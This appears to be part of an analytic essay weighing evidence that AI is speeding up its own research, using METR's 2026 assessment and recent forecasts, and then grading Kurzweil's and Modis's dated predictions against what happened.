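METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that METR saw none that would stop progress from accelerating further.

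The assessment is still the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. It covers the whole research process at a leading company and was written with access to data that benchmark studies lack. But it concerns one company over about a year, and the acceleration on well-specified tasks may not extend to harder ones.

### Reasons to doubt a runaway loop

Anthropic has also measured how much of its research AI leads. Tadepalli describes how the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

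That is a rapid rise, but slower than Tadepalli's baseline implies. With his inputs, the share of work needing people would fall by about 70% in six months, while the share that people led at Anthropic fell by only about a quarter. Using Anthropic's rate in his formula would lower capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8. The comparison is imperfect because people may still lead work that Claude could do, but it is a reason to doubt that capability is already well above the threshold.

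The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the whole feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses a model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop sustains itself only if a 1% improvement in AI raises further improvement by more than 1%. He estimates today's figure at roughly 0.1% to 0.2%.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and that large gains in measures such as the amount of code written bring much smaller gains in progress. He also saw no sign of acceleration when he published in September 2026, but METR's assessment six weeks later is evidence against this.

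A company can double its pace once even if the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, so METR's finding does not refute Naam's main argument. His figure is also compatible with an r above 1, because estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research, while his figure describes a loop in which people still do much of it. The loop should get stronger as AI takes over more tasks. Naam calls for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

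### A forecast for 2027

METR's assessment affected the AI Futures Project most, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, this milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

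They name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. They updated the model by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure, and in half of those the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. They also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which made the predicted date later.

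This method is risky when the observation was so unlikely under the model. The surviving simulations are the extreme ones, and the model may have been wrong in a way that none of them captures. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

The forecast also depends heavily on which value in METR's range is correct. If Anthropic's progress were 1.3 times its historical rate and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2, which is what the forecasters assumed for May. At the upper end of the range, it would be 2.4.

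Some of their other methods depend less on METR. Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research gives late 2027, and extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Both estimates assume that the trend continues through the hardest tasks, and both leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make both dates earlier.

### One speed-up or continuing acceleration?

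Faster progress in AI is not enough to establish a runaway loop. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that technique, and adopting it could speed up progress without any feedback from AI.

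A doubling caused by AI can also lead to different rates of progress later. The table shows the pace of software progress compared with its historical rate, assuming that doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress at any given level of technology, and that human staff used to grow 2.4-fold a year. In the first two rows, staff keep growing at that rate.

| What happens after the pace doubles | At first | After one year | After two years |
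|---|---|---|---|
| AI has doubled research effort once and adds nothing more | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| AI's boost to research effort doubles again every year | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| AI does all the research on fixed computers, with r = 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| AI does all the research on fixed computers, with r = 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 |

In the first row, the speed-up fades because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Even a boost that doubles every year only keeps the pace steady at a higher level. Progress keeps accelerating only in the last row, but all four cases look the same when first measured. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore good evidence that AI has become useful in research, but weak evidence about r.

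Assessing Anthropic again after another year, using the same method, would help distinguish these cases. A pace three times the historical rate would suggest continuing acceleration, while a return to 1.3 times that rate would suggest a temporary boost. A result between 1.5 and 1.8 would be harder to interpret because METR's interval for the benchmark trend runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The benchmarks may also become less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

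The assessors would also need to separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs. Before METR's report, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Davidson's comparison would remove that effect. A company would train models with its newest algorithms and last year's amount of computing power, then calculate how much more computing power the old algorithms need to match them.

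If AI companies published the results every few months, along with the growth of their research staff, AI labor and computing power for experiments, outsiders could estimate r at constant scale. Continuing acceleration from software would mean that efficiency gains got faster even when staff and computing power stayed constant and AI labor grew only because the software improved. No company has held staff and computing power constant, so researchers would have to estimate how much of each gain came from the extra people and computers.

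## Dated forecasts checked against events

It will take at least another year to learn whether AI research keeps accelerating, but the dates of many older forecasts have already passed. Kurzweil expected progress to keep speeding up, while Modis expected it to level off. Both gave numbers and dates, so we can check how far off each forecast was and whether it was too fast or too slow.

### What $1,000 of computing buys

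Kurzweil's formula for price-performance gives 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000, about 11 quadrillion in 2023 and about 110 quadrillion in 2026. By 2026, the predicted figure doubles every ten and a half months.

Processors work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so their measured speed depends on what counts as a calculation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic, a common standard, and notes that AI training usually relies on faster, less precise formats. The table below gives peak speeds, with prices in 2000 dollars. It includes only the price of the processor, whereas Kurzweil's chart covered whole computers, so the real figures look somewhat better than they should.

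| Processor | Precision | Trillions of calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 280, 2009 | 32-bit | 2.2 | 0.6 | Almost 4 times the forecast |
| AMD RX 7600, 2023 | 32-bit | 140 | 11,000 | 75 times below the forecast |
| Google TPU v6e, 2025 | 8-bit | 840 | 50,000 | 60 times below the forecast |

The formula's predictions were still fairly accurate in 2009. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, cited the GTX 280, a graphics card costing about $500, as evidence that a $1,000 computer could now perform about a trillion calculations per second. Over the next 14 years, the formula's prediction rose 18,000-fold, but actual 32-bit performance per dollar rose only about 64-fold. Actual performance per dollar therefore doubled every 2.3 years, in line with Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which gives 2.1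 years for AI processors and 2.5 years for graphics processors in general.

Kurzweil noted in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Dividing the formula by 100 for 32-bit arithmetic puts the 2023 card slightly ahead of schedule and the 2009 card about 375 times ahead, so nearly all of the lead disappeared in 14 years. This allowance lowers the whole curve without changing how fast it rises. The TPU v6e needs no allowance, because Google designed it for neural networks.

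Kurzweil's formula predicted the TPU's level by the middle of 2019, so the TPU, the best chip in Epoch AI's data, was five or six years behind schedule. The delay is also growing, because at the recent improvement rate of 49% a year, hardware takes almost two years to make the progress the formula predicts for one.

Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast was that $1,000 would buy a human brain's worth of computing by about 2023. He put the brain at 20,000 trillion calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Starting from the TPU's 2025 level, computing would reach that milestone between 2031 and 2035 at Epoch AI's range of growth rates. Kurzweil argued that even large errors in his estimate of the brain would shift his dates by only a few years, but that holds only if computing improves as fast as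 his formula predicts. At 49% growth a year, a tenfold error would shift the date by almost six years.

### Grades for his wider predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil counted 147 and graded 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. He combined the first two groups to get an accuracy of 86%.

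"Essentially correct" mostly meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years. For example, he had predicted supercomputers capable of 20,000 trillion calculations per second by 2009. The running machine he cited reached just over 1,000 trillion, but IBM was building one with the predicted speed for 2012. He argued that his critics had expected such things to take decades or centuries longer, or never to happen, so a delay of a few years still supported his view of the future.

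Some of Kurzweil's other grades depend on generous readings. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he graded this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also graded "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" correct because image sensors contain layered chips. Yet he cited analysts who expected chips with the newer kind of vertical connection to make up only 6% of the market by 2015. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes his prediction, from a 2005 talk, that "by 2010 computers will disappear". He meant that small computers would be embedded in clothing and surroundings, which made the prediction hard to prove wrong.

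Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which the volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers reported to him directly, and a second group worked through a website called Youtopia. In 2020, he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. Of the 34 volunteers who took part, 24 rated every prediction.

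| Grader | Target year | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's direct volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second panel | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The remaining predictions were partly correct in Kurzweil's own grading and impossible to decide in the others.

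Dan Luu, who compared the records of several well-known futurists, checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that a magazine article had cited in support of the 86% figure. Luu found 7% of them accurate. Luu also complains that Kurzweil rounds up current trends before extending them. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual increase at that time at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

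These scores range from 7% to 86%, which shows that they depend heavily on who does the grading and how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote, for instance, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which makes a failed prediction look half right. Readers of Armstrong's results also pointed out that a forecaster can restate Moore's law as separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, which are likely to succeed or fail together.

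None of the graders had a good baseline either. Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific and a random guess about the future is nearly always wrong. Predictions by other informed people in 1999 would be a better baseline, but nobody collected their answers to the same questions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies for a method of judging AI forecasts.

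Armstrong used the same scale both times, so the drop between the two target years is more informative than any single score. The volunteers were different, but the fall from 42% to 24% is probably too large for that alone to explain. Longer forecasts are usually less accurate whatever the method, so a lower score would not by itself count against accelerating returns, but the direction of the errors does. The 2019 panel unanimously judged five predictions false, and all five described virtual reality, projected images or artificial touch that had not arrived in the form Kurzweil expected. His most accurate predictions were that there would still be a human underclass and that privacy would remain a major political issue, neither of which required fast progress.

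Some readers suggested that Kurzweil describes the right future but has it arriving twice as fast as it does. If so, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2039. If he overestimated the acceleration, his forecasts should come true increasingly late, and the processor figures show the same pattern.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is more likely to come true. In 2002, he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge questions a computer and a person by text and tries to tell which is which. When AI researchers at a 2006 conference were asked when a computer would pass, their most popular answers were 25 and 50 years away, so Kurzweil's date was earlier than most of them expected.

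The forecast date no longer looks early. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though Quiggin still thinks superhuman AI is 20 years away. AI systems have already proved important mathematical theorems, but people still led most of the research at Anthropic in August.

The outcome will also depend on which definition is used. Imitating a person in conversation is much easier than doing everything any person can do, including physical work. AI could therefore pass the Turing test by 2029, and even do most office work, without meeting Kurzweil's broader description. Kurzweil has also allowed for a later date. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He wrote that in that case Kapor would win the bet, but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct".

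If Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 came true, it would be impressive but only weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns, because he tied the date to copying the brain's methods, and developers did not build today's AI that way. In 2010, he wrote that fully simulating the human brain would take about two decades, which puts it around 2029. He cited a Swiss project that expected to simulate the entire human neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for language and higher-level decisions, by 2018, but this has not happened.

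Cheap hardware can't explain the timing either. The fastest supercomputers reached Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity in 2012, but human-level AI did not follow. He had always said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. Software later improved, and spending on AI chips grew much faster than their performance per dollar.

Kurzweil's wording of his law includes rising investment, but his formula predicts only how much computing $1,000 will buy. If higher spending can make up for a 60-fold shortfall in price-performance, the formula can't have determined the date.

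Human-level AI in 2029 would support other theories as well as Kurzweil's, since it would also fit the timetable Vinge gave in 1993. To favor Kurzweil's explanation over Vinge's, a forecaster would need evidence on a point where the two differ, such as whether price-performance had been rising at an ever faster rate.

### Modis's forecasts of a slowdown

Modis made the opposite mistake. Transistor counts soon passed the ceiling he predicted in 2012, as did Internet use outside the United States and the European Union. The forecasts below, from the same year, did little better.

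| Subject | Modis's forecast in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use in the United States | Had already reached its ceiling of 72% | Over 90% by 2022 |
| Internet use in the European Union | Would rise little above 67% | About 90% by 2022 |
| US economic output | Growth would slow progressively from 2013 | Growth averaged about 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024 |
| Next great milestone | Around 2033 | Modis himself now dates one to 2023 |

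Modis did allow for Internet use in the rest of the world to grow beyond his 33% ceiling later. He expected about ten years of slow growth while poorer countries built the necessary infrastructure, followed by a new S-curve. But the slowdown did not happen, because hundreds of millions of people went online with cheap mobile phones.

Modis's forecast for chips was too low, but he was right that growth would slow. Nvidia's largest chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012, and each half of its largest processor in 2024 had 104 billion, a doubling about every three years instead of every two. Modis had also expected a lull of about 20 years in chip improvement, but Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that the speed of AI chips has grown by 36% a year, partly because of rising transistor counts.

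Modis fitted an S-curve and an exponential to US economic output since the 1920s and found that the S-curve matched the data three times better. The curve was close to its midpoint, which implied that the amount added each year would soon shrink. Output had grown by only about 1.8% a year over the previous 11 years, which included the financial crisis. It then grew by 2.5% a year and the yearly additions kept getting larger, so the S-curve's better fit to past data did not lead to a better forecast.

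Modis also used his list of milestones to argue against a singularity. If the gaps between milestones had kept shrinking exponentially, a new milestone would have arrived every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite within another year. This didn't happen, so he was right that the pattern could not continue. This is evidence against extrapolating the milestone chart to a singularity, but not against Kurzweil's formula for the growth of computing, which never reaches infinity.

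Modis's alternative, an S-curve, did only slightly better than the exponential. After the Internet, which he dates to 1995, the exponential put the next milestone in 2009 and the S-curve put it in 2033. His 2026 paper lists AI as a milestone in 2023. By his dating, the exponential was 14 years too early and the S-curve ten years too late. A single milestone is too little evidence to choose between the two models, especially when the forecaster decides what counts as a milestone.

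### What a hit or a miss can show

A successful forecast supports a model only if rival models predicted something different. Kurzweil's successful forecast for the $1,000 computer in 2009 fails this test. If he had assumed exponential growth without acceleration in 2001, with price-performance still doubling every 1.2 years as his formula gave for 2000, he would have forecast 0.44 trillion calculations per second for 2009. His formula gave 0.6 trillion, and either figure would have looked like a good forecast.

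By 2025, the two curves are far enough apart to compare. The plain exponential gives about 4,400 trillion calculations per second, roughly five times the TPU's actual figure, while Kurzweil's formula gives a figure 60 times too high. Assuming that growth would keep accelerating therefore made his forecast more than ten times worse. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a count of correct predictions because it tests the acceleration that distinguishes his law from ordinary exponential growth.

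A forecast can also look accurate for years after its growth rate has gone wrong. World population stayed close to the forecast from von Foerster's doomsday equation for decades after population growth had begun to slow. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil reported that computing was still on his curve through 2008, although clock speeds had already stalled. Luu recalls that chip engineers widely expected this stall when Kurzweil was writing, and that it was discussed in undergraduate classes. The engineers looked at what was making chips faster rather than extending the shape of the curve as Kurzweil did.

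Luu found that the more accurate forecasters usually knew a field in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the less accurate ones applied one big idea to everything. Luu had Kurzweil's exponential curves in mind, but the criticism also fits Modis, who applied S-curves to chips, railways, diseases and the universe.

Modis's failed forecasts do not show that Kurzweil is right. A trend that passes a predicted ceiling may still have a higher one, and its growth may not be accelerating. Transistor counts, for example, passed Modis's limit while doubling more slowly than before.
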